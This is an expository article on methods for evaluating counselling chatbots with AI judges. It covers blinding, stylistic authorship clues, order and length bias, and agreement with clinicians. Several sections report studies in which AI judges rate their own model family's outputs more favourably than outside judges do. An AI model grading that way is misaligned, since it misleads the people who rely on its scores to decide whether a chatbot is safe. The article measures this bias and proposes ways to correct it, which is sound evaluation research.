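*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* varied both the real and the stated author of answers to medical questions. Readers found the chatbot's answers more empathic under either label. They also found answers more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was. An unblinded comparison of chatbots with therapists could therefore rank them in the wrong order, even if every rater read carefully.

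### What the style gives away

Dialogue can still reveal whether a therapist is human or AI after the labels are removed. *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy* analysed 103 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy that 19 human therapists and 16 AI chatbots conducted with three AI-generated client personas. The AI therapists used more words in fewer turns, were more positive, and followed the client's mood and meaning more closely.

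Two groups of people then rated the transcripts blind. Raters with experience of therapy could reliably tell which therapist was an AI and disliked the AI sessions, while raters without that experience could not tell and preferred the AI sessions. Because the same procedure blinded only the second group, a team has to test its blinding on the raters it will use.

The study's abstract attributes the dislike to the belief that the therapist was an AI. That fits the label experiments, but experienced raters may also have disliked the long, cheerful turns themselves, which would be a legitimate professional judgement. Researchers would have to give the same sessions false labels to separate the two explanations.

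In another study, participants had similar trouble telling who had written replies to couples in therapy. They correctly identified 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, according to Healio (2025). They also responded more positively to replies they believed a therapist had written, although, as in the Danish study, liking a reply may have led them to guess that a therapist wrote it.

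The best current models are much better than inexperienced readers at identifying the source of a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no list of possible authors. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the AI-written texts and mistook only one of 9,687 human texts for AI. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 20% of those from eight other developers. Models rarely named the exact version.

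They often cited small stylistic habits as their reasons. They associated Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, and Gemini with intensifiers and stock phrases. They attributed almost all texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Such mistakes would not necessarily protect a benchmark from bias, because a judge that favours Claude might also favour a model it mistakes for Claude.

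Desai and colleagues used stories, news articles and opinion pieces, so the figures may differ for counselling. But they suggest that earlier, more reassuring findings are out of date. *Know Thyself?* (October 2025) tested ten models and concluded that they were largely incapable of recognising their own writing. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had mostly negative results for computer code. Judges' best accuracy at attributing code to a named model was 82%, on a pair of models that length alone separated 89% of the time. On two other pairs, they did worse than chance because they could tell the styles apart but attached the wrong names.

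Simple tools can find the clues as well. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a basic statistical classifier to tell which of eight models had written a reply, then removed clues step by step. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

| Version of the reply | Correct model identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 81% |
| Opening and closing words removed | 76% |
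| Formatting removed as well | 72% |
| Capitals, punctuation and emojis removed as well | 67% |
| Fully paraphrased by a language model | 72% |
| Fully paraphrased, with all the removals above | 56% |

Counselling transcripts probably reveal which model wrote them more than the average text in this experiment did, because accuracy rose with the number of words available and a MindEval session contains ten replies by the graded model. Accuracy also depended on the task. A classifier trained on other sets of prompts identified the correct model for 95% of arguments and advice, but for only 36% of texts in which the models rewrote a given passage and so had less freedom.

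Rewriting a passage hides which model wrote it better than it hides that a model wrote it. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a classifier picked the correct model out of seven 98.7% of the time for the original passages, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29% after a change of style. Much of the evidence that distinguished AI passages from human ones survived the rewriting. Blinding is therefore more likely to succeed when researchers compare chatbots with one another than when they compare chatbots with therapists.

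None of these experiments shows that a judge uses the clues when asked only for a score. Chae and colleagues note that nobody has established whether stylistic clues bias judges the way explicit labels do. But a judge can be biased towards a style without identifying the author. In a study by Sun and colleagues, the eight judges trusted AI-written health answers more than human-written ones, whichever label the answers carried. Other researchers have found self-preference in blinded texts.

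### Order and length

The order of the replies can also change a judge's verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges that had to choose a winner, each on 1,200 pairs in both orders. Swapping the order reversed 24% of the verdicts for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent.

The size of the position bias depends heavily on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that the share of wins for one position differed from an even split by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong preference for the second text in Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that the bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 language models it tested.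 Order may have little effect on a recent, strong judge, but teams using a small model should check for it.

Some teams save money by taking the judge's most probable first word as its verdict instead of having it write an answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this overstated order bias in every condition they tested. Some judges do not begin their answers with a verdict, and reading one from the first word anyway tends to select whichever reply came first.

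The usual remedy is to judge both orders and count a reversal as a tie. Suppose that in $n$ pairs chatbot A wins $w$ times in both orders and the verdict reverses $f$ times. A's share is then

$$\frac{w + f/2}{n}.$$

If A wins 36 of 100 pairs in both orders, B wins 24 in both orders, and the verdict reverses on the other 40, A's share is 56% when each reversal counts as a tie, or half a win for each side. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) supports treating reversals as ties. The judge's first answer agreed with the reference 47–51% of the time on pairs whose verdict reversed, which is about chance, and 60–69% of the time on the other pairs.

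Judges that score one session at a time have no pair of sessions whose order could be swapped, but the order of the criteria may still affect their scores. Chae and colleagues shuffled the criteria for every run, which is easy to copy.

Length is harder to deal with. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a bias related to wordiness in all five of its 2026 language models. People may have a similar bias. In the study of couples therapy, participants rated ChatGPT's replies 1.63 standard deviations higher than the therapists' on qualities common to good therapy. ChatGPT's replies were also longer, and Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Therapists* notes that the extra detail may have contributed to the ratings.

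*Reliability without Validity* measures length bias as the correlation between how much two replies differ in length and which one the judge prefers. This correlation alone cannot show bias, since the longer reply may be better. A more direct test is to pad a reply with sentences that add nothing and see whether its score rises.

One remedy is to ask all writers for text of similar length. Lamm and colleagues gave the psychologists and the model the same limit of 800 to 1,200 characters. Both usually exceeded it, but by similar amounts, with medians of 1,587 and 1,674 characters. The MindEval team's four-sentence limit had the same purpose, although a chatbot under such a limit differs somewhat from the one clients would use.

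Another remedy is to adjust the scores afterwards. If $s_{im}$ is the score of model $m$ in session $i$ and $L_{im}$ is the number of words it wrote, an analyst can fit

$$s_{im} = \alpha_m + \beta \log L_{im} + \varepsilon_{im}$$

and compare the values of $\alpha_m$, which estimate how the models would score at equal length. The last term covers whatever length and model do not explain. The adjustment assumes that length has no value of its own, which is doubtful in counselling. A chatbot that gives a lecture when the client needs room to talk should lose points for it, and one that takes an extra sentence to ask about suicide should not.

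### How much style to remove

The same objection applies to blinding by rewriting, because in counselling the wording is part of the care. If a chatbot asks the woman "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", a paraphrase might turn this into a suggestion that she consider whether she has had any difficult thoughts. That would make the author harder to identify, but it would also remove the plain question that a clinician would want to see.

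The Danish clinicians' comments show that clues to authorship can overlap closely with quality. The clinicians often took informal or uneven writing as a sign of a human author, and they praised the human replies for being personal and concrete and for challenging the patient. They called the AI replies polished but generic, and sometimes excessively empathetic. Making every reply equally smooth might hide the author but also remove the differences the clinicians cared about. The rough writing did not seem to make the human replies less useful to them, though, so an editor could probably correct spelling and punctuation without much loss.

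The objection therefore applies strongly to paraphrasing but only weakly to removing names and typographical habits. Paraphrasing also doesn't fully hide authorship, since the classifier of Modarres and colleagues still identified 56% of the authors after the heaviest treatment. Smaller changes may be a better compromise. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing two words with synonyms made judges less likely to recognise their own answers and less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. A team that tried this with counselling transcripts would have to leave the words about risk unchanged.

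Even harmless-looking changes to a transcript, such as removing formatting, can hide a fault. If a chatbot answers a grieving man with a bulleted list under a bold heading, he sees that formatting, and a judge scoring communication should see it too.

A paraphrasing model also adds its own style. Chae and colleagues chose Claude Haiku 4.5 to rewrite all their research proposals because it was not one of the judges. However, another Claude model was a judge. If judges favour the style of their own model family, the rewriting could bias that judge in favour of every proposal.

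It is safest to base the main score on the lightly cleaned transcript and use a paraphrased version as a check. If the chatbots rank in the same order on both versions, the clues to authorship that the paraphrase removed probably did not determine the ranking. If the order changes, clinicians can read the sessions whose scores moved most to see whether the paraphrase removed such clues or good counselling.

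## Judges that favour their own model's answers

In MindEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged twelve models, including itself, and ranked its own sessions third. The rank alone does not show whether it favoured itself, because third place could be too high if other judges would have placed the same sessions fifth, and even first place could have been deserved.

Self-preference means a judge rates its own model's output more favourably than other judges rate the same output. Same-family preference is the same effect for output from other models in the judge's model line or from its developer. To measure either, researchers need several judges to rate the same text. If they only count how often a judge picks its own model's answer, a judge whose model writes well will look biased even when it isn't.

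### Answer Rank Bias

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, use a measure that holds the answer fixed and changes the judge. Suppose eight chatbots reply to the woman whose sister has stopped calling, and the eight models behind them each rank all the unnamed replies from 1 (best) to 8. Each reply then has one rank from its own model's judge, $r_{\text{own}}$, and seven from outside judges, $r_1$ to $r_7$. To get the Answer Rank Bias, subtract the own judge's rank from the outside judges' average:

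$$B = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_7}{7} - r_{\text{own}}.$$

A positive value means the model's own judge ranked the reply higher than the other judges did on average. Suppose model A's judge ranks A's reply second and the other seven judges rank it 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8. Those seven ranks average 5, so the bias is 5 − 2 = +3.

If all eight judges rank A's reply first, the bias is 0, even though A's judge ranked its own model's reply above the other seven. If A's judge ranks A's reply sixth and the other judges rank it seventh on average, the bias is +1, even though A's judge ranked five other replies above it.

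This measure can show only a small bias for a strong model. If the outside judges rank its answers 2 on average, the bias cannot exceed +1, because the top rank is 1. The measure also includes some of the other judges' bias, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes others down. If each of eight judges moved its own answer up by $b$ places from an order they otherwise agreed on, the average bias would be $b + b/7$.

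### Eight models judging medical answers

Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba (Qwen). All eight answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted through the online platform OpenEvidence. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, in random order and without model names. It scored them from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, and then ranked them by overall clinical judgement.

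All eight judges favoured their own answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the outside judges did, out of a possible seven (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

| Model | Mean rank from all eight judges | Answer Rank Bias | Own score minus outside judges' score | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
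| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The last column alone is a misleading measure of bias, because it makes Claude Opus 5 look like the most biased judge and the Qwen models look only modestly biased. The outside judges also ranked Opus near the top, and both Qwen judges ranked their own weak answers higher than the other judges did. The bias of Opus is still about as large as it could be, since its win rate implies an average rank of 1.04 for its own answers, compared with about 2.01 from the outside judges. GPT-5.6 Sol had much more room to favour its own answers and did so, ranking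 them at about 1.7 while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

Raw scores can hide a judge's bias towards its own model's answers if the judge scores every model strictly. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

The bias was about the same (+1.26) when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria. It did not clearly depend on the medical specialty. When the researchers put the model's name on every answer to 200 questions, the average bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15, a drop of 0.094 positions (0.040 to 0.148), or about 8%. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce self-preference in this study. Chae and colleagues had found that an "own" label raises scores, but they told the judge outright that the work was its own, which is probably a stronger cue than a product name in a list.

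The second part of the study used 200 teaching cases written for actors who play patients. A model from Mistral, which is outside the four families, played the patient, and each graded model wrote four replies as the physician. The judges ranked the transcripts after two, four, six and eight messages. The average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62, with no clear trend by length. Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations fell from first place to last as they grew longer, but its own judge ranked them higher than the outside judges did at every length.

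Each model wrote only one answer per question, and each judge ranked it once. More importantly, the physicians' review of the answers is unfinished. The study shows that the judges disagree in a pattern that favours their own models, but not that the outside judges are right.

### From medicine to counselling

These were medical conversations, and none of the five criteria concerned whether the patient felt understood. The consultations resemble MindEval sessions in format, so the smaller bias found in them is probably the better guide for counselling, but there is no reason to expect the same figure. The Stanford judges also compared eight transcripts side by side, whereas MindEval's judge is given one at a time. The method carries over well, as does the warning that deleting names is not enough to blind a judge.

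In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models held MindEval counselling sessions and then judged one another's. Four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and GPT-5.2 second. The fifth, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, put GPT-5.2 first and itself last. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a specialised rubric may leave less room for preferences about style.

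The judges' scores are less reassuring than their rankings. The Claude judge gave Claude's sessions 4.84 and GPT-5.2's 3.39 on a five-point scale, a lead of 1.45, while the other four judges gave Claude an average lead of only 0.26. The wider spread of some judges' scores does not seem to fully explain this difference, because the Gemini judge's scores covered almost as wide a range as the Claude judge's but gave Claude a lead of only 0.77. Self-preference may have inflated Claude's lead without changing the order. Such inflation matters when a team uses the scores to decide whether a chatbot is good enough.

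Two tests on mental-health safety found no such effect. One is a cross-developer check in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). The other, in *MHSafeEval* (2026), compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on harmful counselling replies with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of GPT-3.5's replies and 61.9% of Gemini 2.5's. This comparison is weak evidence because agreement rates do not show which judge was more lenient. If each judge under-reported harm in its own family's replies, the two rates could still be nearly equal.

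### How much of the preference is bias

A judge may pick its own bad answer because it cannot tell good from bad on that question. If it got a maths problem wrong, for example, it will probably also struggle to recognise a correct solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated this uncertainty from self-preference. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured the vote again. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference:

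$$\Delta s = s(\text{own answer, rival}) - s(\text{substitute, rival}).$$

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after the correction, and about half of the earlier results that were re-examined lost statistical significance. On one set of maths problems, Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own worse answers with an average probability of 54.1%, of which 20 percentage points remained after the correction. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, none of the apparent self-preference remained.

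The 10.4% figure comes from models that are now old, and larger models tended to keep more of their bias. Uncertainty also cannot easily explain the largest biases in the Stanford study, which were those of GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge that ranks partly at random moves answers towards the middle of the list, at 4.5. This would help the Qwen models' answers, which were near the bottom, but it would hurt Terra's and barely change Sol's.

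Regression can separate strict judges and weak models from self-preference. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, used it on a child-safety benchmark that includes prompts about emotional dependence on chatbots and chatbots as substitute therapists. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 served as judges and were also among the graded models. If $p$ is the probability that judge $k$ finds a reply by model $j$ unacceptable, the regression is

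$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{same}_{kj} + u_k + v_j,$$

where $\text{same}_{kj}$ is 1 if the judge and the model belong to the same family, $u_k$ is the judge's strictness and $v_j$ is the model's tendency to fail. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.350, which multiplies the odds of an unacceptable verdict by about 0.70. A reply with a 30% chance of failing under an outside judge would have about a 23% chance under a judge from its own family. The order of the models barely changed.

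Customer-service research has produced similar results. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges graded complaint conversations, and each favoured its own model family most. GPT-5 had the smallest bias of the four, but the two OpenAI models had the largest in the Stanford study, so a judge's developer is a poor guide to its bias. *GAUGE* (2026) tested agents on simulated users and compared a Claude judge with a GPT judge. On a seven-point scale, the Claude judge's score minus the GPT judge's score was 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents. The Claude judge may have been too generous to Claude agents, or the GPT judge too harsh. The two judges' rankings still agreed closely.

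Judges can favour their own model family even when none of them grades its own text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of openly available models choose between answers in every pairing of the families. They then compared the support each family's answers received from its own judges with the support they received from the other judges. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from Qwen judges and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from Yi judges and 42.1% from the others. Both families therefore had an advantage of 7.6 percentage points, and the average across all four was 6.7. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, gave results that mostly followed the quality of the answers, with a correlation of 0.95. By that method, Qwen seemed strongly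 biased (+0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004).

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other judge models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Several of the strongest models could tell good answers from bad but still clearly favoured their own. However, the test depends on the two scoring models being right that the answers were equally good.

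*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no statistically significant family preference in judgments of answers by three models. The analysis subtracted the human rating of each answer and then the assessment shared by judges from other families. The remaining preferences were between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations. Using human ratings makes the design stronger than most, but a study of three models can't show that other judges are free of bias. Across the studies, self-preference is common enough that a team should test for it, and its size varies too much to rely on another study's estimate.

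### Why a judge might favour its own model

One proposed explanation is that judges favour a familiar style. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked nine judges whether they had written each answer. On programming tasks, judges wrongly passed answers they recognised as their own 1.88 times as often as unrelated models' answers. The ratio was 0.72 for their own answers that they did not recognise. The synonym experiment in the previous section also supports this explanation.

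Judges may favour their own model's answers without recognising them, though. The small effect of names in the Stanford study suggests that judges respond to the style itself. Awuni and colleagues found that a general measure of similarity in style did not predict the judges' choices, but the measure probably missed habits such as lists and hedged claims.

A second explanation is that judges prefer text they find easy to predict. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

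$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ after reading the ones before it. In the study of four families, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other text. These figures correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

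That does not prove that predictability causes the preference, because good answers may be easier to predict, or the same training may make a text both predictable and attractive to the judge. Pombal and colleagues found less support for this explanation. Even among the quarter of texts most predictable to each judge, judges were 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own programming answers as those of unrelated models. On HealthBench the ratio was only 1.03, so predictability may matter more in medical conversation than in code.

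The third possibility is that the judge and the chatbot share standards. A developer trains a model to write what the developer considers a good answer, and the model may apply the same standard as a judge. If one company trained its models to ask about suicide directly and another trained its models to offer comfort first, each company's judge would favour its own chatbot, and one of those preferences might be clinically right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examined style and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training as influences on self-preference.

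If shared standards were the main cause, the bias should be greatest where the criteria leave room for opinion. The HealthBench results partly support this, because the bias was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, both central to counselling, than on those about accuracy or following instructions. But judges also favoured their own programs when the criterion was whether the code passed a test, a bias that shared standards do not explain. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, although it made so few mistakes overall that the ratio overstates the practical harm.

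### What a research team can do

The simplest remedy is to exclude judges from the graded model's family. In Zhu and colleagues' MindEval scores, Claude averages 4.43 and GPT-5.2 averages 3.93 across all five judges. Without each model's own judge, the averages are 4.33 and 3.97, so Claude's lead falls from 0.50 to 0.35.

But the average for Llama 3.3 70B also falls, from 3.40 to 3.18, and most of that fall comes from Llama's leniency towards all the models rather than self-preference. Llama was the most lenient judge overall, and excluding self-scores removes its generous scores only from its own average. A team can correct for this by subtracting each judge's average from its scores first, or by using the same outside judge for every model. An outside judge may be hard to find when the benchmark covers all the leading developers. It may also be less independent than it looks if its developer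 trained it on another company's outputs.

Using a panel of judges from different developers reduces the effect of self-preference without excluding any judge. If the panel has $K$ judges, including the model's own, the model's average rank improves by its Answer Rank Bias divided by $K$. With four judges and the biases from the Stanford questions, GPT-5.6 Sol would gain 0.74 places and Qwen 3.8 27B only 0.08. A small company's counselling model with no judge on the panel would gain nothing and lose places whenever the judges moved their own models above it.

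Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families cut GPT-5's ratio on programming tasks from about 20 to 4.2, a large improvement that still left a clear bias. The judges' accuracy mattered more than the number of families. The weight given to each judge also matters. *CAREBench* gives Claude Opus 4.6 70% of the weight because that combination agreed best with human raters. Two Claude models had the lowest failure rates, but the ranking stayed broadly the same when Krishna-Kumar and colleagues weighted the judges equally and when they removed Opus.

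Panels require more grading, since every judge reads every session. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by rotating the judges, so that each session has one judge and every judge grades equally often. Rotation cancels differences in general strictness but only reduces self-preference, because each model's own judge still grades one in five of its sessions.

Statistical adjustment, as in the *CAREBench* regression, can use all the scores, but it requires several judges to grade the same models. Using a single $\beta$ treats every model family as equally biased, whereas the Stanford estimates ranged from +0.32 to +2.94. Estimating $\beta$ separately for each family would be more realistic but would require more data.

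Teams can also change how the judge scores. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger bias when judges chose between two answers than when they scored each answer or checked it against criteria. This finding favours designs like MindEval's and MentalHealthBench's, though neither removes the bias.

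If a judge favours its own model because both follow a sound clinical standard, excluding the judge or adjusting its scores removes good judgement along with the bias. Other judge models cannot determine whether the preference reflects bias or sound clinical judgement, so a team would need clinicians to rate the sessions on which the model's own judge and the outside judges disagree most.

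## Comparing the judge with clinicians

To check a judge model, a team can have clinicians score the same sessions and calculate how well the two sets of scores match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between judges and experts of 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. The lower figures came mostly from open-ended counselling and complex clinical texts. Such figures are hard to compare because they depend on which statistic the team uses, how many experts' scores it averages, and whether it compares scores for single replies or average scores for whole chatbots.

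### What the statistics measure

Suppose a clinician scores four sessions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a six-point scale, and a judge model scores them 3, 4, 5 and 6. The judge ranks the sessions correctly but scores each one two points too high. If the passing score is 4, the clinician passes one session and the judge passes three.

| Statistic | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely the two sets of scores follow a rising straight line | 1.00 |
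| Kendall's tau (rank correlation) | Pairs of sessions in the same order minus pairs in the opposite order, divided by all pairs | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | How large the differences between sessions are compared with the raters' inconsistencies, ignoring constant leniency | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | The same, but counting leniency as error | 0.45 |
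| Cohen's kappa | Exact matches beyond those expected by chance | −0.14 |
| Mean signed difference | Judge's score minus clinician's, averaged | +2.00 |

Four sessions make six pairs, so if the judge had ordered one pair differently from the clinicians, Kendall's tau would be (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's correlation, which is also common, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

The two intraclass correlations (ICCs) split up the variation in the scores. For $n$ sessions and $k$ raters,

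$$\text{ICC}_C=\frac{M_S-M_E}{M_S+(k-1)M_E},\qquad \text{ICC}_A=\frac{M_S-M_E}{M_S+(k-1)M_E+\frac{k}{n}(M_R-M_E)}.$$

$M_S$ measures the variation between sessions, $M_R$ the variation between the raters' averages, and $M_E$ the remaining variation. In the example these are 3.33, 8 and 0. Because $M_E$ is 0, consistency is perfect, but absolute agreement is only 3.33/(3.33 + 4) = 0.45.

Kappa is most useful for yes/no verdicts. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

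$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose a clinician and a judge each mark 10 of 100 sessions as unsafe and give the same verdict on 88. Only four of the ten sessions that each rater flagged are the same. Two raters who each flagged ten sessions at random would agree on about 82, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also works for ordered scales.

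A lenient judge can still help a team choose between chatbots if it is equally lenient towards all of them, but deciding whether a chatbot is good enough requires absolute agreement, or at least a correction for the mean difference. It helps to report several statistics together, as *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) does for a GPT-5.4 judge of communication skills. The judge's Pearson correlation with the human average was 0.76, its Spearman correlation was 0.72 and its absolute agreement was 0.75, so leniency was evidently not a serious problem. These figures may be slightly optimistic because the researchers chose this judge from several based on its performance on the same ratings.

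### One rater against an average

Clinicians disagree with one another, so no judge can match all of them. Studies therefore often compare the judge's agreement with clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with one another. But many of these studies compare the judge with the clinicians' average score, while comparing clinicians with each other individually. This favors the judge, because averaging cancels some of each clinician's errors and habits, which makes the average easier to match than any one clinician's scores.

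The size of the advantage follows from a short calculation. Put every rater's scores on a scale with variance 1, and suppose any two raters correlate at $r$. The sum of $n$ raters' scores has variance $n+n(n-1)r$, and its covariance with one further rater's scores is $nr$. The further rater's correlation with the sum, and so with the mean, is

$$\frac{nr}{\sqrt{n+n(n-1)r}}=\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)r}}.$$

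If $r$ is 0.40 and $n$ is 3, this gives 0.52. A judge as good as a fourth clinician would therefore score 0.52, compared with the clinicians' 0.40, and wrongly appear better than them.

The formula works well on real ratings. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) analysed ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Two crowdworkers' coherence scores correlated at 0.49, and one crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.63 with the average of the other four, as the formula predicts.

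A judge can still be better than a typical clinician at measuring what the clinicians have in common. With the same $r$ and $n$, a judge that measured it perfectly would correlate with the clinicians' average at 0.82. A correlation above 0.52, the value expected for a fourth clinician, would be some evidence of an advantage, while one between 0.40 and 0.52 would mean the judge was worse than that clinician.

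A fair comparison leaves out one clinician at a time and measures how closely that clinician and the judge each agree with the average of the rest. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) formalizes this as a test of whether a judge can replace human raters. A simpler option is to treat the judge as an additional rater and compare it with each clinician separately.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied matched comparisons to three software-engineering benchmarks. Overall, the best judge from each original study agreed less closely with the human ratings than a human rater did. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better.

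He and colleagues also examined judges' apparent advantage over human raters on the items that people dispute most. An item counts as disputed when its raters gave it different scores, which sometimes happens by chance. Choosing such items lowers the measured agreement among those raters but has no similar effect on a rater whose scores weren't used to choose them. When He and colleagues replaced the judge with a human rater on disputed code summaries, that rater showed the same apparent advantage. A judge of counselling sessions could also show it if a team tested the judge on sessions chosen because clinicians had disagreed about them.

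Some comparisons of judges with clinicians use figures from different studies. *TherapyGym* (2026) reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.56 between its judge's ratings and those of therapists using a scale for cognitive therapy skills. For context, it gives a human reliability of 0.59 from a 1986 study of that scale. The two figures are different statistics, calculated from different sessions and raters, so their closeness is weak evidence that the judge rates sessions as well as a therapist.

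### Four psychologists and MindEval

For MindEval, Pombal and colleagues had four psychologists rate 60 sessions, in which GPT-5 Chat played 20 clients with each of three chatbots. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received five of the rated sessions as examples. Its scores varied between runs, so the researchers ran it 30 times and reported the median result.

Kendall's tau between the judge and the average psychologist was 0.38. If there were no ties, this would mean that they put 69% of all pairs of sessions in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. The other results, also Kendall's tau, vary considerably by axis:

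| Axis | Judge and average of four psychologists | One psychologist and average of the other three | Two psychologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.45 | 0.00 to 0.36 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Assessment and response | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.35 | −0.07 to 0.28 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
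| AI-specific communication quality | 0.48 | 0.12 to 0.42 | −0.01 to 0.30 |
| **Average score** | **0.38** | **0.16 to 0.40** | **0.12 to 0.39** |

On the average score, the judge agreed with the psychologists about as well as a typical psychologist did. Its agreement with single psychologists was 0.27, compared with an average of 0.24 between two psychologists. Its agreement with the psychologists' mean rating was 0.38, compared with an average of 0.31 between one psychologist and the mean of the other three. Comparing 0.38 with 0.24 would exaggerate the judge's lead, because only the first figure uses a mean rating. The judge's small lead means little because there were only four psychologists, and one of them agreed poorly with the rest.

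This counts in the judge's favour, but the psychologists are a low standard for comparison. Pombal and colleagues call values of 0.2 to 0.4 "moderate-to-high" because they are common in machine translation research, but a team might reasonably want better agreement before using the scores to approve a counselling chatbot.

The judge agreed most with the psychologists on AI-specific communication and least on the therapeutic relationship. The psychologists also agreed poorly with one another about the relationship, so it is unclear how much of the judge's disagreement with them there is due to its own errors.

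The check also differed from the main benchmark, which produced the published ranking. The benchmark used a different model to play the clients, and only one of the check's three chatbots, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, was among the twelve it ranked. When the judge and the average psychologist compared two chatbots with the same client, they agreed on the better one 67% of the time. Averaging over 50 clients should make the ranking more accurate than that, unless the judge makes the same mistake about a chatbot across sessions.

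### What averaging over conversations hides

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, called MentalAlign-70k. It used 1,000 messages from counselling datasets, each with one human reply and nine replies by language models. Three experts with psychiatric training scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, without knowing who had written them. Four AI judges did the same, giving 70,000 scores each: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

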